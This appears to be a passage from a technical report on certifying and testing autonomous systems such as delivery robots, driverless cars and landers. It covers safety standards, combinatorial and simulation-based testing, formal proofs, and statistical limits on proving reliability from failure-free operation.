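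Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on data from one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. Congress passed a certification law in 2020, and the FAA revised an advisory circular partly to carry out the law's instruction on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times.

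The comparable standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in vehicle electronics. It grades each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver or other people could avoid harm). Together these grades set a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. A hazard with the worst severity and the highest exposure gets level D if people could hardly ever control it, but level B if nearly every driver could. Without a driver, engineers lose most of their reasons for choosing the lower level, though a pedestrian might still be able to move out of the way.

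This formal credit covers only responses to identified failures. Pilots also handle situations that nobody wrote down. In the flooded runway case, the pilot could notice the standing water from the air and land elsewhere. Everyone on board relies on this ability, but the manufacturer gets no credit for it in the safety assessment.

### Taking the operator away

In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins write that people trust a human to oversee traditional systems and react safely to unexpected scenarios. Without that human, engineers must be more confident that they have understood all the hazardous scenarios beforehand. But they also think that a complete definition of safe conditions may be intractable for a system in a complex, open world. In such settings, removing the operator therefore makes safety depend more on a specification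 that engineers may be unable to complete.

The proposed remedy is to define the context gradually. The context has three linked parts: the operational domain model, the system's autonomous capabilities, and the scenarios in which it uses them. Engineers start with a coarse description and add detail only when a safety analysis shows that they need it. For instance, moisture might matter because it blurs a camera or because it makes a floor slippery. Engineers cannot tell which until they have chosen the camera and tyres, so cataloguing every type of rain early would waste effort.

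This is a sensible way to avoid excessive detail, but it relies on safety analysts to notice what the description lacks. An analyst who never thinks of floods will not ask for floods to be added. Osborne and Hawkins call it inevitable that a system will sometimes leave its domain model. They propose a reduced model, a smaller set of conditions in which the system can continue under restrictions. Analysts identify its triggers in advance, including combinations of changes in the system and its surroundings. For example, a delivery robot might slow down when its camera degrades at dusk. The reduced model extends planned behaviour to more situations, but only those that someone has anticipated.

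The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) describes the same change from the tester's side. When a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Testers must examine the whole cycle in which the system observes its surroundings, interprets what it observes, decides what to do and acts. Military planners call this the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Testers only had to check that the reverser responded correctly to the pilot's lever, but on an uncrewed aircraft they would also have to check how the aircraft decides whether to land on that runway.

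According to a Department of Defense guidebook, traditional accounts of how people will use a system leave many assumptions unstated because humans can infer them. Developers of an autonomous system have to write these assumptions down, although full knowledge of the scenarios it will meet is "effectively impossible". The guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without touching other objects. A requirement that forbids contact with any object also forbids contact with the tool, while a list of objects to avoid will omit something that later enters the workspace. If the engineers delete the difficult requirements as untestable, the designer no longer knows what the arm is supposed to do.

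Human operators sometimes fail to handle unforeseen situations, as the 737 MAX crashes show. But if a system has no operator, the machine or a remote supervisor must handle these situations, or operations must be restricted so that they rarely arise.

### Rules written for autonomous systems

Newer standards retain only some of the old premises. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that road vehicles cause without malfunctioning. Engineers classify scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road trials, and keep watching for them after release. If the standard had applied to lunar landers, Hakuto-R's approach over the crater rim would have been an unknown hazardous scenario, even though the rim was on the map.

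This is an advance on ISO 26262 because it makes engineers responsible for searching for unknown scenarios. It is hard to decide when they have searched enough. The developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and there are numerical limits to how far testing can support that argument.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products now used mainly for road vehicles, reached its third edition in 2023. The developer must write an assurance case, called a safety case in the standard, and either address long lists of possible problems or justify leaving them out. The standard prescribes no particular test or pass rate. The case must cover departures from the operational design domain, including how the vehicle detects them and what it does next. Developers must also choose measurements to check in service whether the case's assumptions still hold. For example, if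 a case assumes that flooded streets are rare, the operator could count them.

The US Department of Defense has a separate policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department last reissued it in January 2023, and its 2025 guidebook treats the directive as current. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon must keep its engagements within limits of time, place and other conditions that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. According to the department's summary, senior officials review such systems before formal development and again before fielding. Testing must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. The military service that owns a weapon must also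 monitor whether changes in its design or operational environment call for more testing.

The process is less advanced in European aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025. The proposal focuses on systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, so a person stays involved. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks manufacturers to define an operational design domain for a machine-learning component and to monitor whether its inputs stay within that domain. The paper covers models that stop learning before approval, so it also assumes fixed behaviour.

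The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on a regulation for automated driving systems. The forum's preparatory guidelines from 2024 call for an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, an assurance case, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. A vehicle should recognise when it is reaching the limits of its operational design domain and, if nobody is available to take over, bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

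These documents mostly require a system to detect when it is outside its specified conditions and reach a safe state. They contain much less about whether it should finish its task. This is usually right for a driverless taxi, because passengers can get out and find another. The delivery robot could satisfy the same kind of rule and still leave a patient without insulin.

### The case for keeping the conventional approach

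The safety record of certified aircraft is a reasonable argument for conventional certification. The FAA has kept the probability figures derived for Concorde because it judges that the safety of aircraft systems in service is still acceptable. The FAA is assessing its own method, but few people who fly regularly would dispute its conclusion. However, the record comes from aircraft with pilots on board, and it does not show how many unforeseen situations ended well only because a pilot intervened.

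The conventional approach can also protect against failures and conditions that nobody predicted. A designer who must assume that any single part will fail doesn't need to predict why. The reverser's lock protects against a controller fault that nobody has imagined, provided that the same fault can't also open the lock. Engineers also add margins for undefined or unforeseeable conditions. Where the circumstances are too varied to analyse, the FAA sometimes regulates the result. Under its brake rule, a single failure may no more than double the distance the aircraft rolls while braking. For some cabin safety equipment, the FAA found no suitable way to define evacuation scenarios, so it dropped the probability requirement and relies on particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

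These methods work best when engineers can list the harmful outcomes, even if they can't list the causes. A system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind ahead of an aircraft, may contain complex software, but the FAA can still group its possible failures into false alerts, misleading information and loss of prediction. Listing harmful outcomes is much harder for a robot that chooses its own actions. Whether a movement is safe can depend on the cargo, so a list of the robot's possible movements would not show which are harmful.

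Defenders also propose restricting autonomous systems until they meet the assumptions behind conventional testing and certification. An operator can keep a driverless shuttle in a fenced lane at low speed, or engineers can place a simple, verified monitor between a complex controller and the brakes. They can then certify the fence or the monitor by conventional means and widen the limits as evidence accumulates. This is probably the best approach for an airport shuttle, since the airport controls the road and can run a bus when the shuttle stops. It is less useful for a robot on public pavements, where nobody controls the surroundings, or for a spacecraft that has to land on ground no one has visited.

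## Why the operating conditions cannot all be listed or tested

A thrust reverser responds to a handful of inputs on runways that engineers can describe. To describe a delivery robot's surroundings as fully, its engineers would have to describe a whole town. The usual argument that nobody could complete such a description, or test everything in it, has four premises:

1. An autonomous system's behaviour depends on many conditions jointly, and on the order in which they occur.
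2. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions.
3. Any list of the relevant conditions is incomplete.
4. A system that passes a test in one set of conditions may fail in a slightly different set.

A system's *state space* consists of all the combinations and sequences of internal and external conditions it could be in. It can be too large to test even if engineers can describe it completely, and they can test every combination they list yet still leave conditions out. People often confuse these two problems. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a control panel with 34 on-off switches. Anyone can describe its possible settings in one line, but there are about 17 billion of them, too many to try on the panel itself. For a robot in a storeroom, engineers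 might list five conditions, each present or absent, and test all 32 combinations. The robot could still fail when somebody spills a drink, because spills are not on the list.

### Joint conditions and their order

Some failures need two or more conditions at once. *Assured Autonomy*, a set of workshop slides by Kuhn, gives two examples from road vehicles. In one, a vehicle's camera missed a white truck against a bright sky. In the other, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of rain, the shifting angle of the car and the direction of the sun. Separate tests in rain and in low sun could have missed the problem.

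The order in which conditions occur also matters, since rain followed by frost leaves ice on the pavement but frost followed by warm rain leaves it only wet. Patriot's clock error depended on how long the battery had been running. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015) adds that an autonomous system's decisions may depend on its past, and that other people and machines respond to what it does. For example, a pedestrian may step in front of the delivery robot because it slowed down.

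Most conditions probably don't affect most behaviour. Air pressure, for example, is unlikely to affect how the robot steers round a bollard. Engineers can therefore divide a system into parts, such as perception, planning and braking, and test each part only against the conditions that affect it. The Department of Defense recommends this decomposition in its 2025 guidebook, but warns that parts which perform well separately may not work together. Decomposition greatly reduces testing when engineers know which interactions they can ignore, but they can misjudge this. The Ariane 5 project wrongly believed it could ignore the interaction between the launcher's trajectory and its reference unit.

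### Counting the combinations

Suppose that twenty conditions affect the delivery robot and that its engineers divide each into five levels, for instance from a dry pavement to a flooded one. The number of combinations is

5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625 ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³.

At a million simulated runs a second, testing them all would take about 95 million seconds, or three years. That is a very generous assumption, because if each run covered a ten-minute delivery, the computers would have to simulate 19 years of driving every second. At a thousand runs a second, testing would take about 3,000 years. Every extra condition multiplies the total by five, so 25 conditions would take more than 9,000 years even at a million runs a second.

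This assumes that conditions stay the same throughout a run. If they can change once, each run has a starting and a finishing combination, which gives 5⁴⁰ or about 9 × 10²⁷ pairs. Most of these changes are impossible; for example, noon cannot become midnight in ten minutes. But even if only one pair in a billion were possible, testing the possible pairs at a million a second would take nearly 300,000 years.

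The Department of Defense estimates that the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may meet "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions of combinations". Its guidebook names these factors:

- **Weather:** temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility.
- **Terrain:** vegetation, structures, elevation, obstacles, the composition and hardness of the surface, snow and ice, colours, and absorption or cooling.
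- **Background:** vehicles, pedestrians, wildlife, bystanders, intruders, friendly forces that are not taking part, and radio traffic.
- **Other actors:** whatever an adversary might do, and the number, roles and communications of any teammates.

Quantities, distances and timing vary as well. The guidebook gives no derivation for its estimate, but the first three groups contain 25 factors, and three levels of each would give about 850 billion combinations. Five levels would give 3 × 10¹⁷. These totals depend heavily on how finely each factor is divided, so they are only rough indications of scale.

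Many combinations can also be ruled out as impossible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example with 36 combinations, two of which break the system's constraints. Constraints on the delivery robot might remove a far larger share, including every combination that pairs snow with a hot afternoon. If they removed 99.9 per cent, 95 billion combinations would remain, and testing them all at a million runs a second would take a little over a day. Adding five more conditions to the list would more than cancel that reduction.

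### Testing combinations of a few factors

A better reply to the large number of combinations is that testers don't need to try them all. Three on-off switches have eight combinations, but four tests can cover every pair of switches: one with all three off, and one for each of the three combinations with exactly two on. For any two switches, these tests include both off, both on, and each one on with the other off.

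Mathematicians call such a set of tests a *covering array* and write it CA(*N*; *t*, *k*, *v*). It has *N* tests of *k* factors with *v* levels each, and every combination of levels of any *t* factors appears in at least one test. *t* is called the array's strength. Any *t* factors have *vᵗ* combinations of levels, and each test can include only one of them, so an array needs at least *vᵗ* tests. Most arrays need more, but according to Kuhn and colleagues the number grows in proportion to *vᵗ* log *k*, so it rises only slowly as factors are added. For the panel of 34 switches, 33 tests cover all three-way combinations and 85 cover all four-way ones. So few tests are enough because each one covers many combinations at once, including 5,984 three-way combinations.

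A short probability argument gives a number of tests that is certainly enough. A random test contains a particular *t*-way combination with probability 1/*vᵗ*, so *N* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*vᵗ*)ᴺ. There are C(*k*, *t*) × *vᵗ* such combinations, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors from *k*. Multiplying this by the probability of a miss gives the average number of combinations that the tests leave out. Once the average falls below one, at least one set of *N* tests must leave out none. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (2016) examines guarantees of this kind and notes that other methods typically produce smaller arrays. For the delivery robot, with twenty factors at five levels, the limits are:

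| Factors covered jointly (*t*) | Fewest tests possible (5ᵗ) | Tests that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 210 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 625 | 9,400 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 56,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 316,000 |

Covering every six-way combination would therefore take about a third of a second at the speed that needed three years for the full set.

Whether testing combinations of a few factors is enough depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. Kuhn and colleagues collected data on failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server, a NASA database and network security software. A single factor triggered 66 per cent of the medical device failures but only 17 per cent of the network security ones. Combinations of up to four factors accounted for at least 96 per cent of failures in all five cases, and combinations of up to six accounted for all of them. Kacker and Kuhn,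 in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, say that nobody has reported a failure involving more than six interacting variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that they do not guarantee finding every defect.

These results strongly suggest that testing can be useful even when the state space is enormous. They are less reassuring about autonomous systems, because most of the evidence comes from conventional software. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures involve few factors because few of a program's branches (the points where code chooses between paths) are complicated. In a sample of avionics software, 94 per cent of 7,685 branch conditions depended on only one or two variables. A neural network that interprets camera images combines thousands of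 pixel values at once, so this explanation doesn't obviously apply to it. The two road examples in Kuhn's slides involved only two or three factors, but somebody chose those factors after the event, in everyday terms such as rain and sun.

The failure data may also undercount failures caused by complex interactions. A failure that needs eight unusual conditions would be rare and hard to diagnose, so its absence from the records is weak evidence that it can't happen. Kuhn and colleagues point out that as engineers fix the simple faults, the remaining ones may need more factors to trigger them. The rule could therefore be least reliable for mature systems, where people most want to rely on it.

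Similar arrays cover the order of events. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests are enough to put any three of them in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. Testers used this method on a military laptop system with eight set-up steps, including connecting five devices by hand. About 7,000 orders were valid and different enough to matter, and the testers settled on 19 tests.

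The Department of Defense defines test coverage as the range of input conditions, and combinations of them, in which testers understand the system. Code coverage is a different measure, and the thrust reverser's tests achieved it in full without including a flooded runway. Kuhn's slides show why combinations can matter more than the amount of data. Researchers trained a model to spot aircraft in 21,151 satellite images of southern California, and it did worse on images from the north. A model trained on only 10,849 northern images did no worse on southern ones. The researchers described each image by 12 features at three levels. The southern set lacked 12 per cent of the pairs of feature values found in the northern images, while the northern set lacked only 2 per cent of the southern pairs. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a large test set can miss more than a small one.

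### Conditions that nobody listed

A covering array can combine only the factors that someone has included in it. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), which gives the view of an engineering working group, says that real environments contain many "unknown unknowns" that designers neither anticipate nor understand.

Lists of operating conditions also go out of date when people find new uses for a system. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. A complete list of conditions for the original mission would not have needed to include the target's speed.

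Engineers can use broad categories to cover conditions they haven't foreseen. If the list includes "any surface with poor grip", they don't have to think of a burst water main. This is good practice and probably deals with a large share of surprises, because many unforeseen conditions have effects that engineers already know about. But a category covers only the effects it describes. The flood water on the robot's route reduces grip, but it also hides manholes and leaks into the motor housing. Tests on ice would have prepared the robot only for the poor grip.

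Engineers also cannot tell from a list of operating conditions how much it leaves out. They can review it, compare it with accident records, and keep adding to it after the system enters service, but some conditions get onto the list only because they have already caused trouble. The Department of Defense recommends continued testing after acceptance, partly because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and partly because many serious failures are very rare.

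### Between one test and the next

Dividing pavement water into five levels requires assuming that one depth can represent a range of depths. Even the three-year test of all 95 trillion combinations would require the same kind of assumption for each of the twenty conditions.

Kuhn and colleagues give a simple case in which such an assumption fails. A cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300, but the programmer has written "less than 300" instead of "300 or less". The machine correctly pays out $299 and refuses $301, so only a test at exactly $300 reveals the error. Ariane 5's reference unit had a similar limit at 32,767, the largest number it could store. Testers therefore choose values at and on either side of every limit they know about, but a trained neural network may have limits that nobody wrote or can read from its code.

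Most physical behaviour changes smoothly, and engineers rely on this when they test a bridge with only a few loads. The same reasoning can work for a robot if they know how fast its performance can change. Suppose the delivery robot passes a pedestrian with 40 centimetres to spare, and each extra kilometre per hour can reduce the gap by at most 10 centimetres. This test then rules out contact at speeds less than 4 kilometres per hour above the tested speed, if nothing else changes. In general, if a test is passed with margin *m*, and the margin can shrink at a rate of at most *L*, then conditions within a distance *m*/*L* of the tested one are also safe.

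So the premise that neighbouring conditions may give different results does not hold everywhere. Where engineers can justify a value for *L*, a test covers a region instead of a point. The Department of Defense warns that a learned component may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts its outputs, so engineers may have no good basis for choosing *L*. They would also need a great many tested regions to cover a space of twenty factors.

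### Proving properties of a model

Formal verification replaces individual tests with mathematical proof. A model checker, one common tool, explores every state of a system model to see whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the tool produces a sequence of inputs that violates it. Other methods use logical proof and can cover infinitely many states. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) gives the example of proving that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is still rotating.

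An engineer might prove that the delivery robot always stops before an obstacle. If it travels at speed *v*, reacts after time *r* and slows at a rate of at least *a*, its stopping distance is at most

*d* = *vr* + *v*²/2*a*.

The robot will not hit an obstacle if it always brakes while the obstacle is farther away than *d*. The proof covers every speed and distance, which no finite number of tests could do. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of at least 2 metres per second squared, *d* is about 0.86 metres.

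The value of *a* is an assumption about the pavement. On wet leaves, the robot might brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared and need 2.55 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid but would no longer apply to the robot. The engineer could assume the worst and set *a* at 0.1, which would cover almost any surface, but the robot would then have to brake 11.55 metres from every obstacle and would hardly move on a busy street. Haugh and colleagues mention that assurance can reduce performance in this way. They also note that proofs are practical only for state spaces of limited size, that some desirable properties cannot be proved, and that changing the system can invalidate the proof.

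Formal verification therefore works very well for large state spaces that engineers can model. Leahy and colleagues explain that engineers may have to verify a model of a complex system instead of the system itself, and engineers cannot model aspects of the environment that nobody knows about. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Its developers wrote 20 formal requirements, used proof and run-time checks, and tested the arm in simulation and on a physical rig. The run-time checks detected faults that the developers had deliberately introduced. However, the experiments also revealed gaps between requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware could do.

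### Searching for failures in simulation

Testers can also look for failures without covering the space evenly. In *falsification*, a program runs a simulation, measures how close the system came to breaking a requirement, and changes the conditions to bring it closer. It might find that the delivery robot passes a pedestrian with 40 centimetres to spare, then vary the pedestrian's speed until the gap disappears.

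*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali and colleagues, 2018) combines this search with covering arrays. An array selects combinations of discrete factors, and the search then adjusts the continuous ones. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), a later paper on the same approach, recommends using arrays alongside techniques such as random testing, because a fault may appear only when more factors combine than the array covers. Random tests alone cover combinations less efficiently. For ten factors with four levels each, Kuhn and colleagues needed 151 planned tests to cover all three-way combinations, but more than 900 random ones.

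A guided search can find a rare failure among trillions of combinations of conditions. If it finds none, testers can't easily tell whether there is no failure or the search missed it. Testers can also estimate the failure rate by sampling conditions in proportion to how often they arise in use, within limits set by the number of test hours.

A search is also limited to what the simulator can represent. ispace could have run many more landing simulations without finding Hakuto-R's fault if none had included the crater rim. The Department of Defense therefore treats simulation as a complement to live testing, and advises testers to include conditions from real operations in simulations and compare the results with those of physical tests.

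### Deciding whether a result is right

A test is useful only if somebody can tell whether the system passed. The rule or person that decides this is the *test oracle*. Kuhn and colleagues consider the lack of a good oracle the most glaring difficulty in testing, since even a thousand inputs help little if nobody knows how the system should respond.

The computers in the earlier example could run 316,000 tests in a third of a second, but a person who spent one minute judging each result would need more than 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. To automate the judging, someone must write down in advance what counts as a pass.

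The simplest automatic oracle detects only crashes and other obvious failures. Programmers can also place assertions in the code, which are conditions that must always hold, such as "the robot is on a pavement or a marked crossing". Kuhn and colleagues report that assertions found 80 to 90 per cent of the errors in tests of smart cards, but a smart card has a precise specification from which to write the assertions. A third option is to compare the system with a model that calculates the expected result.

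Outside the specification, all three kinds of oracle become less useful. Suppose the delivery robot's oracle checks for collisions and late arrivals. The robot that drove through the flood and delivered a soaked parcel on time would pass, while the one that took a safe 80-minute detour would fail. The customer found only the detour acceptable. An oracle written beforehand can therefore check correct service but not acceptable service.

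A test oracle, the check that decides whether a test passes, can often work by detecting bad actions without identifying the best one. Almost everyone would agree that the robot should not hit a pedestrian, so large-scale automatic testing is worthwhile for collisions and falls. However, this doesn't help testers decide whether the robot should turn back when it is carrying a patient's insulin.

### Too large to test, or impossible to write down

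Covering arrays, guided search and formal proof let engineers learn about a vast state space without checking every point, which weakens the claim that the space is too large to test. With a good list of conditions and a reliable oracle, 95 trillion combinations may not be much of an obstacle. The claim is most defensible if it means only that *exhaustive* testing is impossible, since less complete testing can still be good enough for a particular use.

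These methods all start from a list or a model, so none of them refutes the claim that nobody can write down the space of operating conditions. A more direct objection is that engineers could define the space completely as every possible sequence of sensor readings, because everything the robot responds to reaches it through its sensors. This definition fits in one sentence and covers every flood, spill and crater.

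Defining the operating conditions as all possible sensor readings is reasonable in principle but of little practical use. A single greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with about 740,000 digits. The definition also omits distinctions that matter to people. Brown water over solid pavement can produce the same image as brown water over an open manhole. A sealed box of insulin can produce the same readings for the whole journey as a sealed parcel of the same size and weight.

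Engineers can list every input a system could receive, but not every difference in the world that will affect whether its behaviour is acceptable. They can come close to a complete list of those differences in a fenced lane, where the operator controls what gets in. On a public pavement, they can only keep adding to the list as they discover what is missing.

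## What failure-free operation can show

Engineers can't test every condition, so they often run the system for a long time in real or realistic use and count its failures. If it never fails, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, where a trial might be a delivery, an hour of flight or a mile of driving. If the trials are independent and *p* stays constant, the probability that *n* trials in a row all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

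- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

At any higher failure rate, the clean record would be less likely. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is at most 3/*n*. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the delivery robot makes 3,000 deliveries without hitting anyone, its operator can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the collision rate is no higher than one per 1,000 deliveries. To claim a rate no higher than one per 100,000, the operator would need 300,000 clean deliveries, which would take 41 years at 20 a day.

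*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 per cent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor also has to state what they believed about the rate before the test.

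Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is about one per 10⁹ flight hours. Demonstrating that a system meets this limit by operation alone would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft.

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

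That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a vehicle's rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock point out that a vehicle's performance becomes harder to measure as it improves.

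### When the test finds a failure

A long test may well find a failure, and engineers will then fix the fault. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied what should happen next. Their example was a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The system was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and showing this with 99 per cent confidence took about 4,600 demands without a failure.

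After a repair, a regulator might ask for the same test again from the beginning. Starting over ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, so this requirement is less strict than it looks. A system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand has about a 1 per cent chance of passing the test. Its owners could repair nothing and still pass after about a hundred attempts on average.

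Littlewood and Wright count every demand instead. One failure raises the total required from 4,602 to 6,635. The repaired system then needs another 5,635 failure-free demands if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, but only 2,033 if it came on the 4,602nd. The rule assumes that the repair doesn't introduce a worse fault, a limitation Littlewood and Wright acknowledge.

Passing such a test also promises less about the future than people might think. Suppose an assessor begins with no information and treats every value of *p* as equally likely. After *n* successes, the probability that the next *m* trials also succeed is

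∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 4,602 successes, the chance of another 4,602 is only about 50 per cent. The assessor can be 99 per cent sure of just the next 46.

Littlewood and Strigini made this argument for continuous operation in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Without strong evidence from elsewhere, a system must run for about 10⁹ hours without failure before people can give it an even chance of running another 10⁹ hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice, models of a system's structure and the trend in failures as engineers remove faults. They concluded that combining these sources helps, but not enough to validate failure rates as low as aviation's.

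### Why fixing bugs and adding copies don't solve the problem

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system allowed to fail once in 10⁹ ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and even with ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

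One possible shortcut is a *reliability growth model*. Engineers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, then use the trend to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six experimental programs. In one, removing six bugs cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008, and its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line. Their target was much lower. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, so keeping the failure probability for the whole mission to 10⁻⁹ allows at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

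If the straight line continued, engineers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure for one aircraft is a coincidence.) Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Under this model, testing is more efficient at first, when bugs cause frequent failures, but the last few bugs cause failures so rarely that testers would still wait a very long time for them. The calculation also relies on the optimistic assumption that a trend fitted to six points holds over another eleven orders of magnitude.

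Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority answer. The system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability *p* = 10⁻⁶ and the failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3*p*² = 3 × 10⁻¹². With one input a second, the system fails about once in 10⁸ hours, yet each version needs only enough testing to measure a failure rate of one in a million.

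This result depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli show that without that assumption, the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere between 0 and about 1 in 100 per hour. To establish independence, testers would need to measure how often two versions fail together. For an extremely reliable system that rate must be extremely low, so measuring it would require the test they wanted to avoid. For example, suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and two fail together once in 10⁷ hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would predict. Testers would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure in a hundred years of testing.

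The available evidence is against the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. The programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how programs that fail much less often behave. Several versions may still be safer than one, but testing can't measure the improvement at failure rates like 10⁻⁹.

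The limit is much less severe for software that acts only occasionally and can be tested quickly. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) gives 4.61 million tests without a failure as enough to show a failure probability of one in a million at 99 per cent confidence. His test program, for a small piece of control software with a precise specification, ran 320 tests a second on each processor core and checked every answer, so a 32-core computer could finish in under eight minutes. For software that runs continuously, the same calculation requires 4.61 million *hours*, which Ashmore thinks stretches plausibility. The delivery robot is closer to this case, since most of its work is reacting continuously to a street.

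### Adding evidence from before the test

The 3/*n* bound leaves out everything engineers know about a system apart from its test record. They may have used an earlier version for years or proved parts of the design correct. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution assigned to the failure rate before the test. But few people can specify a whole distribution without making up details, and the answer can depend heavily on those details.

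*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many distributions fit that belief. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer after the test, so the assessor does not benefit from assumptions they never made.

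Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a vehicle's death rate is at most *g*, and wants to show that it is at most a higher limit, *b*. After *n* clean miles, the least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly *g* and everything else just above *b*. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence = θ exp(−*gn*) ÷ [θ exp(−*gn*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*bn*)].

If *b* is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and *g* is a tenth of that, the clean miles needed for 95 per cent confidence are:

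| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most *g* | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

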